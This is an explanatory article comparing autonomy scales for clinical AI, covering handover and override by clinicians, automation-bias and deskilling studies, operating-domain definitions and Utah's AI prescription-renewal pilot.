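The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE saw every case before the patient received any advice. From conditional automation upwards, a system handles most cases alone and a clinician sees only a few. In a handover, the system transfers a case to a clinician because it has reached a limit. In an override, the clinician rejects, interrupts or reverses the system's decision or action, whether or not the system has started a handover. A system that is wrong but confident won't start a handover, so the patient depends on a clinician overriding it.

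### From alarm to takeover

Festor and colleagues' example of a Level 3 system is a ventilator that speeds up weaning by giving less help as the patient breathes more strongly. A handover to the clinician might be needed if the patient tires during the night.

The ventilator first has to detect that something is outside its limits, for instance that the patient's breaths have become fast and shallow. It then has to alert someone on duty who is free to act, because an alarm doesn't help if the only nurse is busy with another patient. That person needs to find out how much support the patient is getting, how the ventilator has changed it over the past few hours and what set off the alarm. Finally, they have to correct the problem before the patient is exhausted.

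Festor and colleagues' definition of Level 3 covers most of these steps. The AI must recognise when its output might be inappropriate and request human input. They accept that people will react more slowly than at Level 2, where someone watches constantly, but the delay must be acceptable for the application. They sensibly give no figure, because a patient who is tiring can wait a few minutes but one whose breathing tube has come loose needs help at once.

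They also argue that a system's autonomy can only be assessed in relation to its environment and tasks. Staffing is part of that environment. If a nurse can reach the bed in 2 minutes during the day but needs 20 at night, the same ventilator might meet the definition of Level 3 only during the day.

The definition doesn't specify what the system should tell the clinician or what it should do while it waits. J3016 requires a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking the driver to take over. A program that prescribes for bladder infections can usually hold the prescription, since an hour's delay does little harm. A ventilator can't stop, so it needs a safe setting to return to, such as the last amount of support the patient tolerated.

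In their 2020 proposal in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Bitterman and colleagues focus on the person who takes over, asking whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available. They do not require the system to recognise its own limits, and they set no condition on delay. They do recommend built-in alerts to keep clinicians engaged and aware when software has reduced their role without removing it. Such an alert could come before anything has gone wrong, so that the clinician already has some awareness of the situation when a real handover happens, though clinicians may learn to dismiss these alerts.

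### One duty at different levels

Kim and colleagues keep the human involved at higher levels of automation than J3016 does. Their Level 3 clinician still monitors the AI and the patient, as the driver does at J3016's Level 2. Their Level 4 clinician is the fallback, as the human is at J3016's Level 3. The table compares the four scales that define these duties most clearly.

| The human's part | J3016 | Bitterman and colleagues | Festor and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
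| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest level at which a human watches throughout | 2 | No such level | 2 | 3 |
| Level at which a human only stands ready | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| First level without human backup | 4 | 4, if it follows J3016 | 4 | 5, by implication |

This difference could easily cause an accident. Suppose a manufacturer sells a "Level 3" system using Kim and colleagues' definition, which requires a clinician to monitor it continuously, but the hospital uses Festor and colleagues' definition, which only requires someone on call. The hospital gives the nurse other work, so nobody watches the system. It might not be able to alert her either, because a product designed for constant supervision doesn't need to detect its own doubtful outputs.

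The other scales cover fallback in less detail. The highest-level agent on Ye and colleagues' scale leaves its order for a clinician to sign, so every order reaches a person without a separate handover. The fully autonomous agent in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* passes exceptional cases to a human. The general AI scale that Safavi-Naini and colleagues reproduce lists the AI's role at each level but doesn't specify who takes over when the AI fails.

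### Sorting cases before the AI decides

A handover in the middle of a case is hard because the clinician has to catch up. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* largely avoids this by first sorting cases into three groups: those the AI decides alone, those a clinician decides without seeing any AI prediction, and those a clinician decides with the AI's prediction and the reasons for it.

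The paper applies this to COBIx, a program that reads biopsies from the large bowel. A quality check sends slides that are blurred, folded or show the wrong kind of tissue straight to a pathologist. COBIx sorts the rest into one normal and four abnormal categories. It could report some normal biopsies by itself, but a pathologist would review abnormal ones even when the program was confident, because a mistake about a possible cancer matters more.

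The saving would be useful but modest. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue requests, and 30–40% of these biopsies are normal. Even if COBIx correctly reported every normal biopsy on its own, it would take over only 3–4% of all tissue requests.

The program's confidence is one of six factors the paper uses for sorting. The others are the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the known weaknesses of the AI, and those of humans. Confidence isn't enough on its own because neural networks are often overconfident, including on images unlike those they were trained on, and researchers don't agree on the best way to measure their uncertainty.

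A hospital can't always use a program's known weaknesses to decide which cases to hand to a clinician. The paper mentions a prostate cancer program that performed poorly on several variants, including foamy gland carcinoma and tumours altered by hormone treatment. A hospital could send every patient who has had hormone treatment to a pathologist, because the treatment is in the record, but it couldn't do the same for foamy gland carcinoma, because someone would first have to recognise the variant that the program misses.

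In an earlier scheme described in the paper, the AI also checked the radiologist. It reported mammograms it confidently considered normal and left the rest to radiologists without showing them its predictions. If a radiologist then missed a lesion the AI was confident about, the system warned them. Sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for unaided radiologists, so the scheme found more cancers with fewer false alarms.

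Sorting cases in advance works better for images than for intensive care. A biopsy slide doesn't change after sorting, but a patient on a ventilator can go from a simple case to a difficult one within hours. A system that treats such patients still needs a way to hand control to a clinician during treatment.

### The staff needed for handovers

The autonomy scales that rely on a backup clinician don't specify how much work that clinician can take on. In an invented example, a program handles 1,000 requests a day and hands 8% of them to a clinician, who needs six minutes for each. Those 80 handovers would take eight hours, a full working day without breaks.

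If the handovers were spread evenly over 24 hours, one would arrive every 18 minutes, and one clinician per shift could manage them. But they are unlikely to be so regular. If 20 of them arrive between eight and nine in the morning, a single clinician has two hours of work to do in that hour, and the last patient waits about an hour. Whether a backup is available therefore depends more on the busiest hour than on the daily total.

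If the program were more cautious and handed over 12% of requests, it would need another four clinician-hours a day. A high handover rate also doesn't show that the remaining cases are safe. If the program were wrong in 1% of the 920 requests it kept, about nine patients a day would get a wrong decision that handover couldn't prevent.

### Rejecting, interrupting and contesting

Overriding a system can mean three different things. In the bladder-infection example, a doctor might reject a recommended antibiotic before prescribing anything. She might cancel a prescription that the program is about to send. Or she might change the treatment the next day, after discovering that the drug was wrong, though she cannot undo the dose the patient has already taken.

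The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts autonomous software in much this way. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American doctors use to report their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* guides the wording of codes for services that use AI. The appendix has three main categories. Assistive software provides relevant data without an interpretation, augmentative software produces something like a risk score, and autonomous software generates its own interpretation. The autonomous category has three levels:

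- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician has to implement or reject it.
- **Level II:** an action is on its way, and the physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for example after an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

The AMA uses "autonomous" much more broadly than the other scales do. A program at AMA Level I leaves the decision to the physician, so Bitterman and colleagues would call it assistive, Festor and colleagues would put it at Level 1, and Liu and Liu would put it at A1. The AMA classifies software by what it produces and the role of that output in care, so a program that reaches a diagnosis by itself counts as autonomous even if a doctor then rejects the diagnosis.

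The current wording dates from May 2026. Under the previous version, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), Level II software initiates options with an "alert/opportunity for override" but "may require" a physician's action to implement them, so it was unclear what would happen if the physician did nothing. The new text refers to an "impending action" that the physician can negate, which suggests that the action goes ahead unless the physician stops it.

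Level III used to require a physician's initiative to contest what the software had done. The revised text also calls for oversight and review, typically over several interventions, to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals. For example, a doctor might review a month of automatically adjusted insulin doses instead of each dose. This could reveal that the program regularly gives too much at night, but it wouldn't prevent the first few episodes of low blood sugar.

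These definitions already affect many products. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes that use the taxonomy, compared with one AI code in 2021. The revision responded mainly to applicants' complaints that the boundaries between categories were unclear, especially between assistive and augmentative software.

The table shows where each scale allows for the three kinds of override.

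| Scale | Rejecting advice | Stopping an action | Contesting a completed action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Level 2 | No separate level | No separate level |
| Festor and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2, at any time | No separate level |
| Kim and colleagues | Levels 2 and 3 | Levels 2 and 3, while monitoring | No separate level |
| Ye and colleagues | L2; at L3 by not signing | No separate level | No separate level |
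| Morris's scale in Safavi-Naini and colleagues | Level 2, by not confirming | No separate level | No separate level |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | Levels 1 and 2 | No separate level | No separate level |
| Liu and Liu | A1; at A2 by refusing authorisation | Controls that can suspend an action | No separate level |
| AMA | Level I | Level II before it starts, Level III while it continues | Level III, through later review |

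Some of the entries are inferences from brief definitions. In practice, a clinician can contest a completed action at any level, but most of the scales don't include this in their definitions of the levels.

The AMA doesn't define a "reasonable opportunity" to stop an action. A 30-minute delay with an alert might be reasonable at a staffed clinic but useless if the alert goes to a doctor who is asleep. Utah's draft rules don't accept a clinician's silence as meaningful review, so under those rules a Level II program that acted after nobody answered its alert would have acted without meaningful review.

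Interruption also has to leave the patient in a safe state. Turning off a ventilator's weaning program should return the patient to steady support. Stopping a machine while it is lifting a patient could leave them hanging above the bed. In their paper on AI that acts physically, Liu and Liu argue that human control belongs at the point where intervention can affect the outcome. For the lifting machine, this would probably mean a control within reach of the nurse at the bedside, because a supervisor watching six rooms on a screen might press the button too late.

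### Withdrawing a system's permission

Handover depends on the system detecting a problem, while override depends on a clinician noticing it. The A0–A4 gradient adds controls that don't depend on either. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that support those actions no longer hold.

Suppose an A3 program prescribes for bladder infections. If a patient's kidney test is missing, the hospital's rules might withhold her prescription. If the connection to the laboratory fails, the rules might downgrade the program to A2 for the day, so that a doctor has to release every prescription. If an audit finds that the program has been choosing the wrong dose, the hospital might suspend it. Any of these could happen even when the program gives its prescriptions the highest confidence rating.

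*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* similarly proposes moving a task to a more restrictive tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or unreliable, the program is being used for a purpose it wasn't validated for, an error would be hard to reverse, or the recommendation affects vulnerable or underserved groups. Clinicians can also trigger a higher level of review, for instance when the output doesn't fit what they know about the patient.

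This approach treats autonomy as a permission that can change during the day, whereas the SAE scale assigns each feature a fixed level based on its design. A hospital that can lower a program's autonomy has a useful way to respond to problems that affect many patients at once.

Finding the staff for a downgrade at short notice is difficult. In the example with 1,000 requests a day, a downgrade to A2 would send the other 920 cases to a doctor. Even at one minute each, reviewing them would raise the day's work from eight clinician-hours to about 23. A hospital without those hours would have to delay treatment or let doctors approve prescriptions they had barely read, which would be little safer than leaving the program at A3.

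### How well clinicians reject wrong advice

Any scale in which clinicians are responsible for catching errors depends on their ability to recognise them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, makes clinicians less likely to do so.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

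Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did so.

The gap between the groups overstates how much the errors misled physicians. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases and the other group on only three, so even a physician who spotted every planted error had less help. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from lost help and how much from harm. The cases were also fictitious, and an AI that is wrong half the time is a poor model of current software. But such frequent errors should have made the physicians more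 suspicious, so they might be no better at catching the mistakes of a program that is nearly always right.

A study of a larger set of decisions shows why people accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with CORA, a program that answers questions and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

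CORA raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%).

In those 48 decisions, physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The citations were supposed to help physicians check the answer, but they seem to have persuaded many of them to accept a wrong one.

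Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which questions had convincing citations, so those questions may also have been harder. The numbers are small, and everyone answered alone before using the AI, with no separate control group. The result still fits an earlier randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

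Studies of pathologists found lower rates of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI use in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

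In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. These figures are descriptive because the researchers had too little suitable data left for their planned statistical tests.

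Ranking these studies by their percentages would be misleading because the percentages cover different kinds of decisions. Chanda and colleagues' 64.6% covers only decisions in which the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, while the 7% and 0.6% include many in which the AI was right and there was no error to resist. A low overall rate of harm can result from good clinicians or from an AI that seldom errs, so a hospital that relies on overrides needs to know what happens when the AI is wrong.

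Clinicians who can override an AI may not improve on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 clinicians who worked with AI on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone, as it should have if clinicians had reliably kept the good advice and rejected the bad. A trial of this size could have missed a small advantage, so the result is weak evidence that overrides are useless, though it is a stronger reason not to assume they help.

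These studies all concern advice that a clinician can accept or reject, as at the AMA's Level I. None tested whether a doctor can stop an action in time at Level II, or notice at Level III that a treatment needs stopping. Those tasks are probably harder, because the doctor may not be looking at the case when the error occurs.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A clinician who takes over also needs the skill to do the work without the system. Bitterman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AI might train clinicians or weaken their skills through lack of practice and reduced attention.

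The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

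Researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

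The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. A commentary published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the finding "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

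The study does not support a conclusion that strong. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

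The examinations with AI are also a problem for the deskilling explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the rate with AI in these centres was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without it. The AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else may have lowered detection whether or not AI was used. The difference could also be due to chance, as it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

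Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period, in order to rule out other effects of time. It is therefore more plausible that the doctors were paying less attention than that they had forgotten how to find polyps. The researchers suggest something similar, that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off.

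It is also uncertain how much the fall in detection harmed patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after routine AI use began, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but the study was too small to detect a modest change. The fall is worrying enough to justify the randomised crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for, but the study does not establish that routine AI use caused the fall.

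### Alerts, practice and simulation

If lapses of attention are the main problem, better alerts might help. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* would reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions and use less disruptive cues elsewhere, so that doctors don't start ignoring them. It would also have hospitals monitor how often clinicians override the AI, how often they bypass the safeguards and how burdensome they find them. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, similarly recommends "cognitive friction", meaning deliberate obstacles to a quick approval, when an AI agent moves to a high-risk step.

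An override rate means little by itself. If doctors override 5% of a program's recommendations, they may be catching every error or rejecting good advice while accepting the bad. The hospital has to check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected recommendations to find out which.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think for themselves before relying on automation. A common version asks doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Answering first may have protected them in other cases, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so this can't be determined.

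In Liu and Wu's small trial, cues about accountability improved physicians' accuracy when they appeared at the moment of disagreement. Such cues only work if the doctor has already formed her own opinion, so they would not help if a program acts before anyone has looked at the case.

The evidence on training before use is mixed. Planted errors lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores even after a 20-hour course. The course may still have reduced the effect, but every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with diagnostic exercises using a chatbot. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

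The Polish study suggests that regular work without AI might not be enough to keep doctors' skills up. Nearly half of the examinations analysed after the AI arrived took place with it off, so if AI caused the fall in detection, it did so even though the doctors had plenty of practice without it. A hospital that schedules AI-free days should therefore also measure how well its doctors do on them.

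Bitterman and colleagues recommended simulating system failures to sustain clinicians' skills in areas that become routinely automated. This would be particularly useful for handovers, because a good system gives clinicians few difficult ones to practise on. A hospital could send the doctor on call an invented bladder-infection case with an allergy missing from the record or a misleading summary, and record how long she takes to respond and whether she finds the problem. If she typically needs 25 minutes and the patient could safely wait only ten, the system doesn't have the backup that its level assumes.

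## Placing the same system on every ladder

A hospital needs to know which level applies to a program before it can check whether it has the backup that level assumes. Two hospitals using the same scale can assign different levels to the same program, because one may classify the whole product and the other only the part that writes prescriptions.

### A product, a task or a single action

The example here is an invented program for patients with high blood pressure. It collects the readings they take at home, reminds them when a blood test is overdue, works out whether a drug dose should change and writes to them about the result.

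The 2020 proposal in *The Lancet Digital Health* would give this program one level, based on its intended use. That was reasonable when most medical AI did a single job. For this program, the one level would have to cover both a reminder about a blood test and a change of dose.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* classifies each functional task separately, because autonomy and its risks appear in particular clinical actions. Judging by its examples, a system for dental implants could be at three levels at once. Its software would be at L1 when marking features on an X-ray and at L2 when proposing where the implant should go. A robot guiding the drill along the path the dentist approved would be at L3.

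Liu and Liu's A0–A4 gradient applies to an even smaller unit, a task paired with an action in the workflow where the system runs. In the blood-pressure program, the task might be to manage a patient's drugs, and the actions might include ordering a potassium test and raising a dose. Each pair could have its own level. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for AI in kidney care, recommends something similar without numbering the levels. An agent could look for missing tests automatically, while riskier actions would need a clinician's confirmation or go straight to a clinician.

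Smaller units give a more accurate description but take more work. A hospital with 30 programs, each able to take five actions in four departments, would have up to 600 combinations to classify. Many would get the same level, but someone would have to check which ones.

Dividing a system into parts can also hide errors that pass from one part to the next. Suppose a patient's blood pressure cuff is too small and gives readings that are too high. The program follows its rules correctly and raises the dose, and the patient faints. The dosing rules would still pass a test that used accurate readings. In their separate paper on AI that acts physically, Liu and Liu argue that the complete loop from perception through decision to action should be governed and validated as one unit. The same reasoning applies when a program changes a dose of tablets. A hospital can assign a level to each part, but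 it also needs to test the parts together.

### What belongs in the operating domain

The scales also differ in how they describe the conditions in which a level applies. The 2020 proposal lists the medical domain, health-care system and population. Festor and colleagues give no list, but insist that a level makes sense only relative to an environment and a task. They point out that a failed robot lawnmower does far less harm than a car that drifts out of its lane on a motorway, even if both are equally autonomous.

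The dental scale has the most detailed version, the "clinical operating domain". For the blood-pressure program, it might look like this:

- **Setting:** a general practice whose patients measure their blood pressure at home
- **Modality:** readings from an approved cuff, and recent blood tests
- **Patient category:** adults who are not pregnant
- **Procedural scope:** raising or lowering the dose of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, by one step
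- **Contraindications:** severe kidney disease, or an earlier allergic reaction to the drug
- **Reversibility window:** how long someone has to correct a wrong dose before it causes lasting harm

The reversibility window has no counterpart in J3016's operating domain. The dental paper contrasts planning the stages of orthodontic aligners, which a dentist can revise, with cutting bone, which is irreversible. It also treats patient categories as relevant to more than accuracy. Children move during scans, have a mixture of milk and adult teeth and need a carer's consent, so a system might warrant less autonomy with them than with adults.

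Liu and Liu propose an "automation scope of practice", which records a system's permissions as well as its operating conditions. "Scope of practice" is also the term for the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. For the blood-pressure program, the record could let the program raise the lisinopril dose by one step at a particular practice, but only if the patient's latest potassium result is normal. The dental domain contains most of the same information, though the level determines who must approve the change.

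The scales disagree most about the domain at the top level. J3016's Level 5 has an unlimited domain, and Level 5 in the 2020 proposal covers any medical setting. On the dental scale, the permitted domain narrows as autonomy increases, and L5 systems work only in a "highly restricted" one, such as a remote screening unit. Kim and colleagues also allow a Level 5 system to have a defined scope. A program that screens for one eye disease without a clinician would therefore not meet J3016's definition of Level 5, but could qualify for the top level under rules like the dental scale's.

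Restricting highly autonomous systems to narrow domains is sensible safety advice, but making that restriction part of the definition means "Level 5" can describe either the most versatile system possible or one of the most specialised.

### Two examples on seven ladders

The table places two systems on the main ladders for medicine in general, along with the general AI scale that Safavi-Naini and colleagues reproduce. One system shows a doctor a list of possible diagnoses as soon as she has entered the patient's symptoms and test results. The other is the blood-pressure program, in three set-ups:

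- **Advice:** the program recommends a new dose, and the doctor writes any prescription herself.
- **Approval:** the program prepares each new prescription, and the doctor has to release it.
- **Action within limits:** the program changes doses by itself within its operating domain and passes other cases to a doctor on call.

"Own example" marks a placement that closely matches an example from the scale's authors. All the other placements are inferences from the definitions.

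| Ladder | List of possible diagnoses | Blood pressure: advice | Blood pressure: approval | Blood pressure: action within limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitterman and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Festor and colleagues | 1 | 1 (own example) | 1 or 2 | 3 (own example) |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 (own example) | 3 | 3 | 4 (own example) |
| Ye and colleagues | L2 | L2 | L3 | No level |
| Morris's scale in Safavi-Naini and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
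| Liu and Liu | A1 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

A system that lists possible diagnoses can be at Level 1, 2 or 3, depending on the scale, although the doctor makes the diagnosis in every case. Someone who knew only the 2020 proposal and read "Level 3" in a brochure would expect the software to handle cases by itself, when it only lists possible diagnoses.

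The ladders are more consistent about the blood-pressure program. Its level doesn't fall on any of them as its authority grows, and all six ladders that have a level for action within limits place that set-up above the others. The order is mostly the same across ladders when only the authority changes. It varies more when the tasks differ, as in the earlier comparison between a drug pump and an agent that drafts treatment plans.

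The ladders also differ in which changes move a system to a new level. Moving from advice to approval clearly changes the level only for Ye and colleagues, Morris, and Liu and Liu. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order, which is one step further up, and that step changes the level on nearly every ladder in the table.

Several placements depend on details that a short description would omit. A blood-pressure program that followed fixed limits but never questioned a strange reading would not qualify for Festor and colleagues' Level 3, even though it acted alone. If the doctor on call stopped work on Friday evening and the program kept changing doses without any backup, it would, on a literal reading, move from Level 3 to Level 4 for the weekend. Its level would rise because the practice had become less safe, although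 the software had not changed.

On Liu and Liu's gradient, the boundary between A3 and A4 is uncertain. A program that makes single dose changes under fixed rules fits A3, "bounded delegated action". One that follows a patient for a year, tries different drugs and revises its own plan is closer to A4, "adaptive autonomous management". Many useful blood-pressure programs would probably fall between the two.

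### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a real system that resembles the blood-pressure example. Doctronic, a health technology company, is piloting an AI that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

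A patient first proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The AI checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent symptoms and blood tests, and whether the drug is working.

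Doctronic's AI can authorise a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days if a renewal fits the guidelines. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The 192 permitted products include many blood pressure drugs, such as lisinopril. The AI can therefore renew a patient's lisinopril, but unlike the invented program, it cannot raise the dose.

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases. All the levels in this table are inferences, and the last row uses the classes in Utah's draft law of November 2026.

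| | Phase One | Phase Two | Phase Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
| Physician review | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it | Every renewal, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Bitterman and colleagues | 3, by intended use | 3 | 3 |
| Festor and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Liu and Liu | A2 | A3 | A3 |
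| Utah's draft law | Assistive | Directive | Integrated autonomous |

The 2020 proposal assigns the same level throughout because the product is meant to renew prescriptions by itself. Under that reading, the physician in Phase One is like the test driver in a Level 4 prototype car, whose presence does not change the car's level. Liu and Liu classify the workflow, so the same software moves from A2 to A3 when physicians stop approving renewals in advance.

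A dispute about the pilot arose from much the same difference. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board was worried about what the agreement would eventually allow, while the state described what was happening in April. They could both be right, so assigning the system a level would have helped only if the level specified which phase of the pilot it described.

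Most of the ladders do not distinguish Phase Two from Phase Three, although physicians would review far fewer renewals in Phase Three. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals in a month, physicians would review all of them in Phase Two and 50 to 100 in Phase Three, plus any cases referred by the AI, a patient or a pharmacist. Utah's draft law probably does distinguish the phases. Its directive class fits Phase Two if the state approves the protocol, because a physician still reviews every renewal afterwards, whereas in Phase Three no provider would review most of them. According to Nonalgorithmic, both classes could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

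The early results are reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that the pilot was still in Phase One and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. When the AI and clinicians disagreed, the risk was at most "minor-to-moderate". But a physician could stop every mistake before it reached a pharmacy, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how safe Phase Three would be. The disagreements are better evidence because they show what the AI would have done alone.

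The AI also relies heavily on what patients remember and report. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Access could reveal, for example, a poor kidney result that the patient had forgotten. Requiring access would probably not change the pilot's level on any of the ladders in the table, because the AI's authority to renew would stay the same.

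Utah has since approved pilots that cover more of the consultation. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three, for initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that they could eventually run without human review. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, whereas an initial prescription requires deciding what is wrong and which drug to use. Both would be at A3 if the AI could issue them without approval, so the level would not show how much more clinical judgement the acne program needs.

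### Whether one number is enough

The 2020 proposal's levels leave out severity of harm. In the Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI has the same authority, and therefore the same level, for renewing vitamin C as for renewing apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but could be fatal for a patient who has started to bleed.

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* rates autonomy and impact separately, then combines the ratings to decide how strict the controls should be. Its example compares a summary for a research team's internal use with an explanation of a trial for people deciding whether to take part. The same degree of autonomy is much riskier in the explanation, because a mistake could lead someone to join a trial they don't understand.

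*Toward Autonomous Clinics* goes further and proposes reporting four dimensions separately. For the blood-pressure program, the robot dimension would be nearly empty, since the only hardware is a cuff. The AI's abilities would be the same in all three set-ups, because it works out the same dose each time. Only the need for human input and the division of authority would change. The four-part description would therefore show that a practice that moved the program from advising to acting had given it more permission without making it better at choosing doses.

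A single label is easier to use than a full description, and easier to build into a rule. A nurse starting a night shift can remember "A3" but probably won't read four paragraphs about each program. These are good reasons to have a label, but the nurse still needs to know which patients the program may treat and whom to call when it fails.

As Nonalgorithmic describes Utah's draft law, a hospital would have to state in writing which of the three classes each AI tool belongs to. The hospital would also have to record the version, the patients, who may act on the output, when a clinician must review it, who hears about failures and who answers legal claims. SAE likewise expects a driving level to come with an operating domain. Combining a label with a short record seems better than using either a bare number or a long profile, provided that staff can find the record when they need it.

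A single number also encourages people to treat the top of the scale as the goal. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, has a four-level scale for autonomous prescribing. It places most commercial products at Level 1 or 2 and argues that AI needs to progress towards Levels 3 and 4 to deliver its full value. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some work. If doctors in a practice can approve every dose change in ten minutes a day, moving to A3 would save them little time.

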